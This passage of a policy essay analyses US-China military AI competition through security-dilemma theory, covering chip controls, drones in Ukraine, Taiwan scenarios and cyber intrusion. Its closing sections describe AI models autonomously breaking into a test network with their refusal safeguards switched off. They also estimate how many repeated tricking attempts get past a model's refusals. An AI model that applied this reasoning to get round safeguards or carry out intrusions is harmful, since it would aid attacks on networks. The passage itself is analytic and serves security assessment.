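| Both modernize in parallel | Both move after the same breakthrough or war, and so do other countries | They cite the technology or recent battles |
| Firms, military services and domestic politics drive spending | Moves follow elections, budget deadlines and product launches | They may name the rival, because this helps to win money |

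Only reaction produces a spiral.

Stated reasons are poor evidence of whether a country is reacting to its rival or to domestic politics, because an official who fears China and a company that wants a contract will both mention China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes the National Security Commission on AI, which was full of industry insiders and chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. In 2021 the commission warned that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans." It recommended a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and closer ties between the military and commercial AI companies. Its members may well have been sincere, but some of their industry also stood to gain.

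Companies have motives for developing AI that do not depend on China. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* points out that profit drives AI development and that the leading companies are not building weapons. OpenAI would presumably still want a better model than Google's if China had no AI industry.

Militaries can also rush programs for domestic reasons. Scharre gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors, whose developers were under schedule pressure and ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect. That effect later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The program's manager blamed some of the haste on a funding deadline. So if the Pentagon cuts short the testing of an AI system, fear of China is only one possible cause.

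### The record since 2018

The main moves since 2018 give each explanation something to work with.

| Date | Move | Do officials or official documents cite the rival? |
|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | The Pentagon creates a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, and an AI strategy follows | Yes: Chinese and Russian investment in military AI |
| July 2019 | China's defense white paper says that intelligent warfare is approaching | Yes: it blames the United States for intensifying competition |
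| March 2021 | China's five-year plan calls for faster intelligentization | No |
| February 2022 | The Pentagon merges its AI and data offices | No: better coordination |
| February 2022 | China launches a national computing plan | No: economic competitiveness |
| October 2022 | The United States restricts sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China | Yes: Chinese military modernization |
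| August 2023 | The Pentagon announces Replicator, a plan for thousands of cheap autonomous systems | Yes: China's advantage in numbers |
| December 2024 | The United States tightens its chip controls, and China bans sales of gallium and germanium to it | Yes, on both sides |
| December 2025 | President Trump says Nvidia may sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers | As a customer more than a threat |
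| January 2026 | Hegseth issues the new military AI strategy | He calls military AI a race |
| April 2026 | The Pentagon requests $54.6 billion for its autonomous warfare office | Mostly no: changes in drone warfare |
| September 2026 | Trump and AI companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence | The deadlines set under it concern company safety, not China |

The dispute over chips is the clearest case of one country reacting to the other. In December 2024, one day after the United States announced new export controls, China announced a ban on exports of metals used in chipmaking and named the United States as the target.

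But the chip dispute differs from Jervis's version of an arms spiral, in which each side adds to its own strength, because export controls are meant to limit the other side's. The controls may make China want more AI hardware while making it harder to get. China's spending could then stay moderate because it cannot buy the best chips, even if it is more afraid than before. Wallace's test cannot distinguish this case from one in which China is not afraid.

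The evidence that each country is reacting to the other's AI is weaker for weapons. American officials presented the Replicator program as an answer to China's large number of ships, missiles and troops. The Pentagon might have started it even if it had known nothing about Chinese military AI.

China's five-year plan and computing plan look more like parallel modernization than an arms spiral. The Chinese government describes the computing plan as a way to build competitiveness for future development, according to Hanso's *More than Meets the AI* (2025). China already had 633 large data centers by 2023. Neither plan names the United States, but this is rather weak evidence because Chinese planning documents seldom name foreign rivals. The PLA writers Kania studied were much more open about their fear of falling behind.

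The American drone request also fits parallel modernization fairly well. Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting comptroller, explained it by saying that "drone warfare is rapidly reshaping the modern battlefield" (DefenseScoop, 2026). Any army that had watched the war in Ukraine might give the same reason. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* gives a longer list of reasons. It names China first, followed by Russia, Iran and North Korea, and then criticizes low American munitions stocks and slow purchasing.

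Domestic politics explains several moves that reaction to a rival does not. Trump's decision on the H200 let powerful chips go to China, the country the controls were meant to restrain, and he presented it as good for American jobs and taxpayers. What happens to the $54.6 billion depends more on the midterm elections than on anything China did in 2026.

Politicians also use China in arguments about domestic regulation. Vice President Vance worried that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." (quoted in Lawfare). In May 2026 Trump postponed an order on reviewing advanced AI models before their release. He told reporters that "we're leading China" and that he did not want to get in the way of that (Ferguson 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*). He signed a weaker version of the order in June.

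The September accord is harder to explain as part of a race with China. Reuters reported on December 3 that six American companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. A government that thought only about beating China would be reluctant to give its own companies this extra work. The commitments are voluntary and probably take the companies little time, so I would not call them strong evidence that the race is over, but they do suggest that more than one fear shapes Washington's AI policy.

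Ferguson reads the same years differently, as two "barely controlled" races, one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers. He thinks a deal between the governments would also calm the companies. This is a fair challenge to the skeptics, because commercial competition and rivalry between governments can intensify each other. A company may build a better model only to beat another American company, but Chinese officers will still have to consider what the Pentagon could do with it.

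On balance, the United States and China have reacted to each other's moves on chips and have modernized their militaries in parallel, but there is little evidence that either buys AI weapons in direct response to the other's. This judgment is shakier for China, because PLA procurement notices rarely give reasons and no Chinese equivalent of congressional budget debates is available to supply them.

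### How large the gaps are

Wallace's definition also requires rivals to be roughly comparable. For AI, the answer depends on whether one compares computing power or models.

The United States has far more computing power than China. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied one of China's largest AI data centers for the research group Epoch AI. They counted the cooling units visible in satellite images, estimated how much electricity the buildings could use, and worked out how many Huawei chips that would support. They estimate that the chips now running there are equivalent to about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, a common unit of comparison. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power.

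The estimate is uncertain, with a 90 percent range from 36,000 to 141,000, but even at the top of that range Horinger would have only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. Comparing two sites does not establish how the two countries compare overall, since China could have many medium-sized centers. However, Cottier and Bye found only two others in China likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

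Chip production supports the same conclusion. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Nvidia will produce about 25 times as much total computing power as Huawei, and describes export controls as a major constraint. Epoch AI projects that Nvidia's advantage in usable high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to move data quickly, will shrink from 73 times Huawei's supply in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. But it also projects that Nvidia's lead in computing power per unit of memory will grow from nearly three times to nine over the same period.

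The models are much closer. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) covers models that anyone can download and run, and measures each one's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model reached the same score on a combined set of tests. On December 3 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

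Kimi was 64 days behind when its developer, Moonshot, released the weights on November 4. The rest of the 93-day lag accumulated afterward, because the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Using a second measure, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for open-weight models since January 2026. Raschka also warns that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, so the true American lead could be longer.

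These scores also don't measure military strength, since the Pentagon can download Kimi as easily as the PLA can. Computing power may matter more if an army wants to run thousands of AI agents at once, and the American lead in computing power is far larger than three months.

### Does a gap calm the leader or alarm the follower?

There is little evidence that a large lead has made the United States relax. Trump cited the American lead as a reason to keep going. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would not bring it to half of Nvidia's, but still supports keeping the export controls. It warns that three million H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until at least 2028.

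This is reasonable if the controls cause the gap, since a government whose lead depends on restricting its rival cannot relax the restrictions just because the lead is large. But it also means that people can cite either a wide gap or a narrow one to argue for the same policy.

Leaders have also feared gaps that did not exist. In the late 1950s, American experts believed the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles, and they pushed to catch up quickly. A 1961 intelligence estimate put the Soviet total at four missiles, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) recounts from Daniel Ellsberg's memoir.

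A shrinking lead seems to worry Americans more than a small one does. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, analysts thought it could cut the American lead to weeks. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) describes the reaction in Silicon Valley. That reaction fits Taliaferro's use of prospect theory, since a leader whose lead is disappearing faces a loss. It also fits a model that Hatz describes, in which closely matched competitors are especially dangerous.

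The mood in China, the follower, is harder to judge. After Kimi K3, Chinese companies released little of note for two months while American companies released a series of leading models. The commentator She Zongming wrote in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (2026) that people had begun to ask whether Chinese models were finished, and greeted Kimi K3.1 Pro with the words "China is back." By late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a lag of up to nine months. But She Zongming's article is about pride and market position, and is not evidence that Chinese leaders fear an attack.

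Each government can pick whichever of the two measures frightens it. An American official can compare models and see a rival three months behind, while a Chinese official can compare data centers and see a rival with 14 times the capacity at a single site, knowing that American policy is partly responsible for the gap. If the American official then tightens the controls to protect a three-month lead, the Chinese official has one more reason to think that the United States means to keep China weak.

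## Whether AI favors attack or defense on the battlefield

A lead in chips or models frightens a rival mostly because of the advantage it might give in a war. If AI mainly makes territory easier to hold, China can tolerate a large American lead and the United States can settle for a small one. But even evenly matched armies have reason to be nervous if AI mainly makes territory easier to take.

A new technology can favor defense on one of Jervis's two questions, the relative cost of defense and the value of striking first, and favor attack on the other. *Offset X Evolved* (2025), from the American think tank Special Competitive Studies Project, argues that clear sensor coverage of a battlefield favors defense but also "raises the risk of preemption." Sensors make it easier to hit troops crossing open ground, but also aircraft parked on a runway.

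### RAND's four competitions

*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), a study from the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, breaks war down into four smaller contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralized against decentralized command, and attack against defense in computer networks. The study offers a framework and a preliminary assessment, but does not measure AI weapons in use. Its reasoning draws on combat models, cost estimates and historical cases, according to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*.

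RAND expects AI to favor quantity over quality. An autonomous aircraft needs no life support or pilot training, and an air force can store it for years, like a missile. China's crewed J-20 costs about 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter resembling the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would.

RAND researchers test this with Lanchester's square law, a model of attrition from the time of the First World War. It defines a force's strength as the lethality of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. The number is squared because a larger force both fires more shots and gives the enemy more targets. Suppose 300 excellent fighters, each nine times as lethal as a cheap drone, meet 950 drones. The fighters' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones' is 950², or 902,500. The drones win with about 300 left. The nine-to-one ratio comes from Germany's Me 262 jet and the American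 P-51 in 1945, and the researchers think it is probably about the best that either side could achieve against a sophisticated opponent.

A force must outnumber its opponent by more than three to one to beat a ninefold advantage in lethality. At a price ratio of 4.7, three cheap aircraft cost 64 percent as much as one expensive one. If both sides spent the same, the expensive aircraft would have to be about 22 times as lethal (4.7²) to draw.

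However, the square law assumes that all the aircraft can join the same fight. Drones that lack the range to arrive together lose much of the benefit of their numbers. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* points out that RAND also expects sophisticated platforms to still have a role. And an attacker can buy cheap drones as easily as a defender can, so the result favors whichever side can manufacture more of them.

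The contest between hiding forces and finding them bears more directly on whether to strike first. AI can search satellite images and radar returns faster than any analyst, but RAND researchers think it could also add to the fog of war. They imagine "fog of war machines," software that would direct decoys, generate fake radio traffic, and move real forces while no satellite is overhead. An essay in War on the Rocks adds that an army could put fake artifacts into its genuine signals so that an enemy never gets clean examples to learn from.

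RAND argues in part that combining data from many sensors is an "NP-hard" problem, which means that no known method is sure to solve every large case quickly. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because a commander needs a good guess, not a perfect answer. RAND also makes the simpler, stronger point that even a superintelligent AI cannot analyze information it does not have.

Hiding launchers among decoys can remove almost all the advantage of firing first, even if the missiles stay the same. In an invented example, two sides have 100 missile launchers each, and each launcher fires once, with a 60 percent chance of destroying the enemy launcher it targets. The side that fires first destroys 60. The 40 survivors fire back and destroy 24, which leaves the first side ahead by 76 to 40. If each real launcher instead sits among five decoys that the enemy cannot tell apart from it, only one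 shot in six is aimed at a real launcher. The first side then destroys 10, loses 9 in return, and ends up ahead by only 91 to 90.

RAND also expects armies to keep "mission command," in which senior officers set goals and local units decide how to reach them, because forward units will still know things that headquarters does not. An army that works this way loses less if the enemy hits its headquarters first. RAND finds that AI could come to favor defenders in computer networks by helping programmers write software with fewer flaws.

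### Drones and armor in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine provides the largest body of battlefield evidence. *Non-Great-Power Conflict* calls the offense-defense balance "genuinely unsettled," but says the war arguably points toward defense, because cheap drones and constant surveillance have made massed armored assault "ruinously expensive." Tanks have to gather and cross open ground to attack, while defenders can stay dug in. Ukraine's Avengers software made attacking even harder for the Russians. By September 2024, it was scanning drone video and flagging about 12,000 Russian targets a week.

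Ukraine's defense ministry counted 819,737 successful drone strikes in 2025, all confirmed on video, which killed or seriously injured more than 240,000 Russian soldiers, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores* (2026). The total for 2026 had passed 800,000 by June 22 (Oliynyk, 2026, *Ukrainian drones have struck over 800,000 Russian assets in 2026 so far*), raising the daily average from about 2,250 strikes to about 4,600. Forces News' *Ukraine is winning the AI drone race* puts Russian casualties from drones at 35,000 a month, compared with an average of about 20,000 in 2025.

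Drones also account for a growing share of the damage. Ukrainian officials credited them with four-fifths of the Russian targets destroyed or damaged in 2025 and with over 90 percent of Russian losses by June 2026. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) reports that in September Mykhailo Fedorov, the former defense minister, put them at 95 percent of battlefield strikes. The three figures measure slightly different things, and they come from a government that wants its allies to see its drones as a success.

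The figures also leave out the harm Russian drones do to Ukrainians. They show that drones have made the fighting very destructive, but they are weaker evidence of which side benefits. *‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026) describes how Ukraine, badly short of soldiers, increasingly holds its front line with machines, which is better evidence for a defensive advantage.

Attackers have found uses for drones too. Analysts at the Institute for the Study of War (ISW) think Russian drone strikes on Ukrainian supply routes probably contributed to Russia's advances in 2025. By January 2026, ISW reports, Russian drones were systematically hitting supplies up to 100 kilometers behind the front. Dug-in defenders still need food and ammunition driven up to them. Their artillery is also exposed. Petrov reports in *Ukrainian Defence Minister outlines UAV interception gains and capability shortfalls*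 that Fedorov wants newer shells because older ones lack the range to be fired from outside the drones' "kill zones."

### How much of this is AI

Most of the drones that first caused such heavy losses in armored attacks had a human pilot and little or no AI. Breaking Defense (2025) reported in March that 0.5 percent of Ukraine's drones had AI guidance. One analyst estimated that the military wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought that year.

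Later figures cover only parts of the force. According to Trench Art, AI guidance spread widely among short-range drones in 2025 and reached longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026. Rozouvan (2026) reports in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* that Ukraine fired more than 10,000 Hornets, which can fly over 200 kilometers, at targets inside Russia in three months of 2026, and that most of those strikes used AI guidance. But Vivdych (2026) found in *20% to 70%* that 70 percent of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard trail a fiber-optic cable, up from about a fifth. A cable defeats jamming while leaving a person at the controls, so it solves much the same problem as AI guidance.

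A drone described as "autonomous" may only be following a pre-programmed route, without recognizing anything it sees. A Russian security source used the word in this sense when telling the state news agency Tass that most of the Ukrainian drones attacking Russia fly autonomously. Some Russian drones have more autonomy than this. Russia struck Kyiv on December 2 with drones that use an autonomous guidance system, and some Russian designs can find and choose a target without an operator, according to Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*.

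AI's clearest effect is on accuracy. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* estimates that autonomous navigation raises a drone's success rate from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. At 20 percent, a unit uses an average of five drones for each hit, and at 70 percent it uses about 1.4. Even if the guidance doubled the price of a drone, the cost of a hit would fall by more than 40 percent.

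That saving helps both a defender aiming at a tank and an attacker aiming at a supply truck. The war in Ukraine is therefore decent evidence that cheap drones favor defense on land, but weaker evidence that AI does. The defenders' advantage appeared before AI guidance was common, and it might shrink as attackers get better at hunting trucks, guns and drone crews.

### A drone and its interceptor

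Jervis's question about cost is easiest to answer for long-range drones and the weapons that shoot them down. Russia fires Iranian-designed, propeller-driven Shahed drones at Ukrainian cities, and commonly published estimates put the price of each at about $35,000. A Ukrainian Sting interceptor drone costs about $2,500, and an American Patriot missile costs about $4 million. The number of shots needed to shoot down a Shahed is an assumption.

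| Interceptor | Shots per drone destroyed | Cost per drone destroyed | Defender's cost per dollar of attacking drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sting | 3 | $7,500 | $0.21 |
| Patriot missile | 2 | $8 million | $229 |

A defender can afford to miss often with Sting drones, because it could fire 14 at each Shahed before spending more than the attacker. Using Patriot missiles instead would bankrupt it. Switching from missiles to small drones can therefore reverse the answer to Jervis's question, even if the attacking weapon stays the same.

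But the 21-cent figure leaves out many of the defender's costs. The defender needs interceptors to cover every city, while the attacker can choose just one to strike. The defender also pays for radars, crews, and the damage from drones that get through.

The attacker can change its weapon too. Jet-powered drones, which are faster and harder to catch, now make up to two-thirds of some Russian attacks (Rozouvan, 2026, *Jet-powered UAVs make up two-thirds of some Russian strike packages*). Ukraine was shooting down 55 percent of them by late September, and President Zelenskyy said that Russia planned to spend $12 billion on jet drones and loitering munitions in 2027 (Zoria, 2026, *Ukraine’s jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*).

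At a 55 percent kill rate, Russia has to launch about 2.2 jet drones for each one that arrives. If Ukraine stopped 90 percent of the slower propeller drones, Russia would have to launch 10 of them for each arrival. Jet drones would then be the better buy as long as they cost less than about 4.5 times as much as propeller drones. So a defense that works well against one weapon gives the attacker a reason to buy a more expensive one, and the defender then has to improve its interceptors. Ukraine has already shot down a jet drone with a laser.

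AI is used in both attack and defense. Perennial Autonomy, which makes the Hornet, also makes Merops, an interceptor system that *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) describes as AI-powered. The company's founder, Eric Schmidt, chaired the commission that warned Americans about China's AI plans.

### Across the Taiwan Strait

A war over Taiwan would differ from the war in Ukraine in some ways that help the defender and others that help whoever shoots first.

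To invade Taiwan, China would have to send troops across at least 130 kilometers of open water. Ships cannot dig in, and an invasion fleet is harder to disguise than a column of trucks. A weapon with the Hornet's range could reach across the strait from Taiwan, and software that identifies vehicles can be trained to identify landing ships. Taiwan could use short-range drones against troops who reached the beaches. As Jervis and Blagden both argue, water already favors the defender, and AI could well add to that advantage.

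But Taiwan has weaknesses that Ukraine does not. Allies can send supplies to Ukraine overland, while almost everything Taiwan imports arrives by ship or plane. The island's ports and runways cannot be moved or hidden, and China could try to close them without landing troops. In such a blockade, Taiwan and its partners would be the ones sending ships across water watched by Chinese drones.

China probably has the advantage in numbers too. It supplies an estimated 80 percent of the critical electronics in Russian drones, according to *Non-Great-Power Conflict*, so its factories could presumably equip a very large Chinese drone force. If RAND is right about quantity, this advantage matters more than it used to. The United States would have to bring its drones from much farther away, and Steckler identifies eight bottlenecks that slow the American military's adoption of AI.

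Both sides would also rely on long-range missiles and aircraft. American forces would fight from ships and a few bases in places such as Japan and Guam, while Chinese forces would depend on airfields, ports and missile launchers along the coast. If AI helps each side find the other's launchers and aircraft, both have more to gain by firing early. Jervis's two questions could then have opposite answers, because the invasion might become nearly hopeless while each side still had a strong reason to strike the other's bases before the fleet sailed.

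In the 2026 war with Iran, the United States hit more than 13,000 targets and used AI to sort intelligence, rank targets and plan attacks, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026). Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, nonetheless judges that the air campaign failed. Scharre (2026) concludes from the war that cheap drones and AI now let weaker states strike American rear areas. The war suggests that an air force with AI can hit many targets quickly without winning, which should make the United States and China doubt that an opening strike would settle a war over Taiwan. However, China has far more weapons to fight back with than Iran had.

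### What leaders think the balance is

Governments choose their forces before they know how a war would go, so a mistaken belief that attackers have the advantage can do as much harm as a real advantage, as may have happened in Europe in 1914. *Non-Great-Power Conflict* likewise argues that if leaders come to believe that large numbers of cheap autonomous drones are decisive, they will feel pressure to out-produce their rivals, whether or not the belief is true.

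Governments could easily misjudge whether AI favors attack or defense. *Strategic competition in the age of AI* (Black, Eken and colleagues, 2024) lists "deep uncertainty" about AI's effects among its most important findings. RAND's later study is also tentative, but ScienceBlog's account of it says that the cheaper swarm wins "every time." A minister who read only that account would be much more certain than the researchers are.

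The belief that AI favors attack can also shape policy before any weapon exists. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) of Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, expect AI to weaken or get around existing defenses, though they knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority. They think "readying a broad diversity of attack vectors" is safer than trying to protect current systems, because the United States could then always retaliate. They admit this might set off a destabilizing arms race. China would see the new ways to attack but would have to trust that they were meant for retaliation.

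Planners could also draw opposite lessons from Ukraine and Iran. An American planner could conclude from the burned-out tanks in Ukraine that an invasion of Taiwan would fail, while a Chinese planner could conclude from Iran that cheap drones can keep American forces at a distance while an invasion succeeds. Both would feel safer, but their conclusions contradict each other, so at least one of them would be wrong.

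Some evidence could narrow the disagreement:

| What to watch | Sign that defense has the advantage | Sign that attack has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Ground combat once both sides have many AI-guided drones | Attackers lose far more than defenders for each kilometer they gain | Armored forces break through and keep going |
| Air defense, counting misses and damage | Stopping a drone stays cheaper than building one, even after new models appear | Each new model costs the defender more than the attacker |
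| Searches for ships and mobile launchers | Decoys fool most of them | Most find the real target |
| Forces left after a surprise attack | The victim can still hit back hard | The victim has lost most of its missiles and aircraft |

Outsiders can observe the ground fighting and, to some extent, the air defense. Hiding and surprise attack matter most for the decision to strike first, but armed forces study them mostly in secret exercises. The United States and China may each learn how well their own decoys work against their own software, but neither can safely ask the other for its results.

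## AI in computer networks: intrusion, espionage and attack

A government can break into its rival's computers to learn how well the rival's decoys work. Such break-ins create their own security dilemma, because access that lets a government read a missile unit's files may also let it disable the unit's missiles.

### Breaking in to stay safe

As Buchanan (2017) argues in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, two states that mean each other no harm, but do not trust each other, will often find it prudent to penetrate each other's systems. In a review of the book, *The Security Dilemma of Cyberspace*, Kello (2017) reduces the argument to three steps:

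1. A state that wants to be able to attack a rival's network in wartime has to break in during peacetime, because sophisticated malicious software takes time to build and requires close knowledge of the target.
2. A state that only wants to defend itself has reason to break in too, because watching a rival's hackers at work reveals their weapons and future targets.
3. A state that discovers an intruder cannot be sure which kind it has found. Even a defensive intruder learns things that would help an attack, so the victim treats any break-in to a vital system as a threat.

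The United States has broken into foreign networks both to defend its own and to prepare for attack. In the 2000s it hacked Chinese hackers to find out who they were and how they operated, and used the information to guide its defenses, as Ben Buchanan told Sebenius (2017). Buchanan wondered what the Chinese would have thought if they had discovered the intrusion. Early in the Obama administration, American hackers also broke into Iran's air defense, financial and transportation systems to prepare for war in case nuclear diplomacy failed.

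The difficulty of telling espionage from preparation for attack is, in Jervis's terms, a problem of offense-defense differentiation. It is older than computers, since a human agent can steal plans one day and wreck machinery the next. Kello thinks it is worse in computer networks. A satellite can watch an enemy's troops from a distance, but a state can learn what a foreign hacking unit can do only by getting deep inside its computers. A state that seeks reassurance this way therefore alarms the other side.

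States also worry about each other's cyber weapons because they know the weapons exist, but not how powerful they are or where they are aimed. Buchanan considers this partial knowledge the most dangerous condition.

AI could weaken the first step of his argument. If software can break into a network within hours, a state has less need to hide inside that network for years beforehand. Rivals might then find fewer intruders in peacetime, but they would also lose the warning that long preparations can give.

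### Why hacking has not led to war

*Roundtable 10-6* (Nye, Kollars and colleagues, 2018) is a set of reviews with a reply from Buchanan. It discusses why there have not been more wars over network intrusion if states constantly break into each other's networks and find it threatening. One reviewer, Jon Lindsay, accepted that intrusion is continual but doubted that it makes war more likely. Buchanan agreed that nobody had yet answered a cyberattack with a military strike.

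Lindsay cited the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider's study of war games in which American officials and officers played through crises. Early in a crisis, the players avoided cyberattacks because they seemed too provocative. Later they preferred ordinary weapons because cyberattacks seemed less effective. An attack also risks exposing how the hackers got in, so a government will often prefer to keep reading its rival's files.

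Another explanation, based on Jervis's theory, is that states can survive most intrusions. A state that loses secrets is embarrassed and perhaps poorer, but it still has its army, so it does not need to retaliate.

Some hacking has little to do with the security dilemma, because the attackers aren't trying to protect their own networks. Rebecca Slayton, another reviewer, pointed out that China's industrial espionage is mainly for economic gain, and that the United States and Israel sabotaged Iran's nuclear equipment to keep it from building a bomb.

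Buchanan replied to Lindsay that officials do misread intrusions. In 1998, American officials feared that a break-in to military computers was preparation for a crippling attack by Saddam Hussein's hackers. The intruders were three teenagers and a twenty-year-old who had done it for fun. Buchanan fears that leaders could make a similar mistake during a crisis, when they are less patient.

*The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) treats both sides as partly right. It examines the geopolitical conditions under which cyber capabilities lead to escalation, and identifies some mechanisms that can calm a dispute and others that can inflame it. On this view, decades of mostly harmless spying are poor evidence of what would happen if the United States discovered Chinese hackers in its air defenses during a standoff over Taiwan.

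### Stronger, and easier to cripple

The damage an intrusion could do depends on how much a military relies on its computers. Schneider (2016) argued in *Digitally-Enabled Warfare*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, that digital technology makes a force both more capable and more vulnerable. Once a force depends on its networks, she wrote, it may have to choose between absorbing a "debilitating first strike" and striking first to save them.

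A hypothetical example shows which side is tempted. Suppose a highly digital force has a strength of 120 with its networks and 30 without them, while an older force has 80 with its networks and 70 without them.

| Matchup | Before any attack | After the first side cripples the other's networks |
|---|---|---|
| Old against old | 80 to 80 | 80 to 70 |
| Digital against digital | 120 to 120 | 120 to 30 |
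| Old against digital | 80 to 120 | 80 to 30 |

A military gains little by striking first if neither side relies on digital technology, but a great deal if both do. The temptation is perhaps strongest for a less digital force facing a digital one, because a successful first strike would turn a losing position into a winning one. The digital force can foresee this, so it also has a reason to strike first, even though it is ahead.

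Backups would help. If each digital force gave up 10 points of strength to keep 80 points when its networks failed, a first strike would leave the attacker with 110 and the victim with 80. But backups are unpopular because their drawbacks are obvious in peacetime. In *America's Digital Dependency and the Capability/Vulnerability Paradox*, Schneider observes that training to fight without digital systems takes time away from learning to use them well. She also defends the old technology in American nuclear command, which is inefficient but harder to hack.

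Schneider's argument extends fairly naturally to today's AI models, although she was not writing about them. In another article, she identifies centralization and dependence on data as conditions that could make the information revolution destabilizing, and AI may increase both. If thousands of units use the same model, an enemy who finds a flaw in it may be able to mislead them all. Units also lose access to a model that runs in a distant data center if the enemy cuts the link or disables the center. Large data centers, such as the one at Horinger, are easy to find in satellite images.

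However, AI can also make a force less dependent on its networks. A drone that recognizes its own target keeps working after the enemy jams its radio, which is one reason Ukraine wanted AI guidance. If copies of a model are stored at many bases, an enemy cannot disable it by destroying one building. The danger of losing an AI system also depends on what it does. An air defense network that lost the software that identifies incoming missiles would leave the country exposed, while a week without AI office assistants would mainly disrupt paperwork for the Pentagon's three million staff.

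The military effect of hacking also depends on which side needs its networks more. Slayton cites the political scientist Erik Gartzke, who argued that if attacking armies rely more on command and control than defending ones, an advantage for hackers would help military defenders. China would have to coordinate hundreds of ships and aircraft to invade Taiwan, while Taiwanese troops in prepared positions could fight for a while without orders. But American forces crossing the Pacific to help would also rely heavily on their data links.

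### What AI can now do

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a small, weakly defended company network and left a route in. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on it. AISI then spent five months on Zero Energy, a much harder network with stronger security and no route left in. On December 1, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had broken into this network in every run they completed, without human help.

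| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The times and costs come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The fastest run took five hours and cost about $50. Even the median cost is very low by military standards, since a million dollars would pay for about 6,000 attempts at that price. The institute had not seen models in its earlier tests form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools in this way.

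Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the network had automated protection but no people or AI responding to the attack, and that one standard Windows defense was off. A setup mistake also gave the models more access than AISI had intended. They had no passwords but in effect started with a foothold inside the network.

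Other conditions may have made the task harder. The models had no internet access, and the network had no real users, whose mistakes often give attackers a way in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the institute regards the results as "a floor, not a ceiling." The number of runs was also small. A model that succeeds 78 percent of the time would still succeed in all twelve runs about 5 percent of the time.

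Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports clearer limits from separate tests. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of the "Hard" challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any "Elite" challenges. A well-run military network with alert defenders may be closer to the "Elite" challenges than to Zero Energy, though no public test can confirm this.

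States are already using AI for intrusion. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* describes an espionage campaign against about 30 organizations, including government agencies, in which an AI model ran most of the operation. Anthropic, whose model the hackers used, attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The spying does not show whether the group also wanted the ability to do damage, which is the uncertainty Buchanan described.

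The American response has some features of a spiral. The consulting firm Booz Allen, a major US government contractor, tested American and Chinese models and found meaningful offensive capabilities in both. Its report, *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), concludes that the United States must "create and sustain cyber overmatch." The firm would probably profit from such a policy, so the report is weak evidence of what the government believes, but a Chinese planner might take it as the government's view.

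### How long restrictions can last

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards than the version AISI tested. It gives a more permissive version only to approved security specialists and monitors their use of it. This gives defenders a head start, as long as attackers cannot get around the safeguards or find an equally good model elsewhere.

The safeguards have improved but still sometimes fail. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests in tests designed to trick it, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of succeeding, someone who tried eight times would have about an even chance of getting at least one answer. In practice, monitoring might stop that person earlier, and a single answer is rarely enough to carry out an attack.

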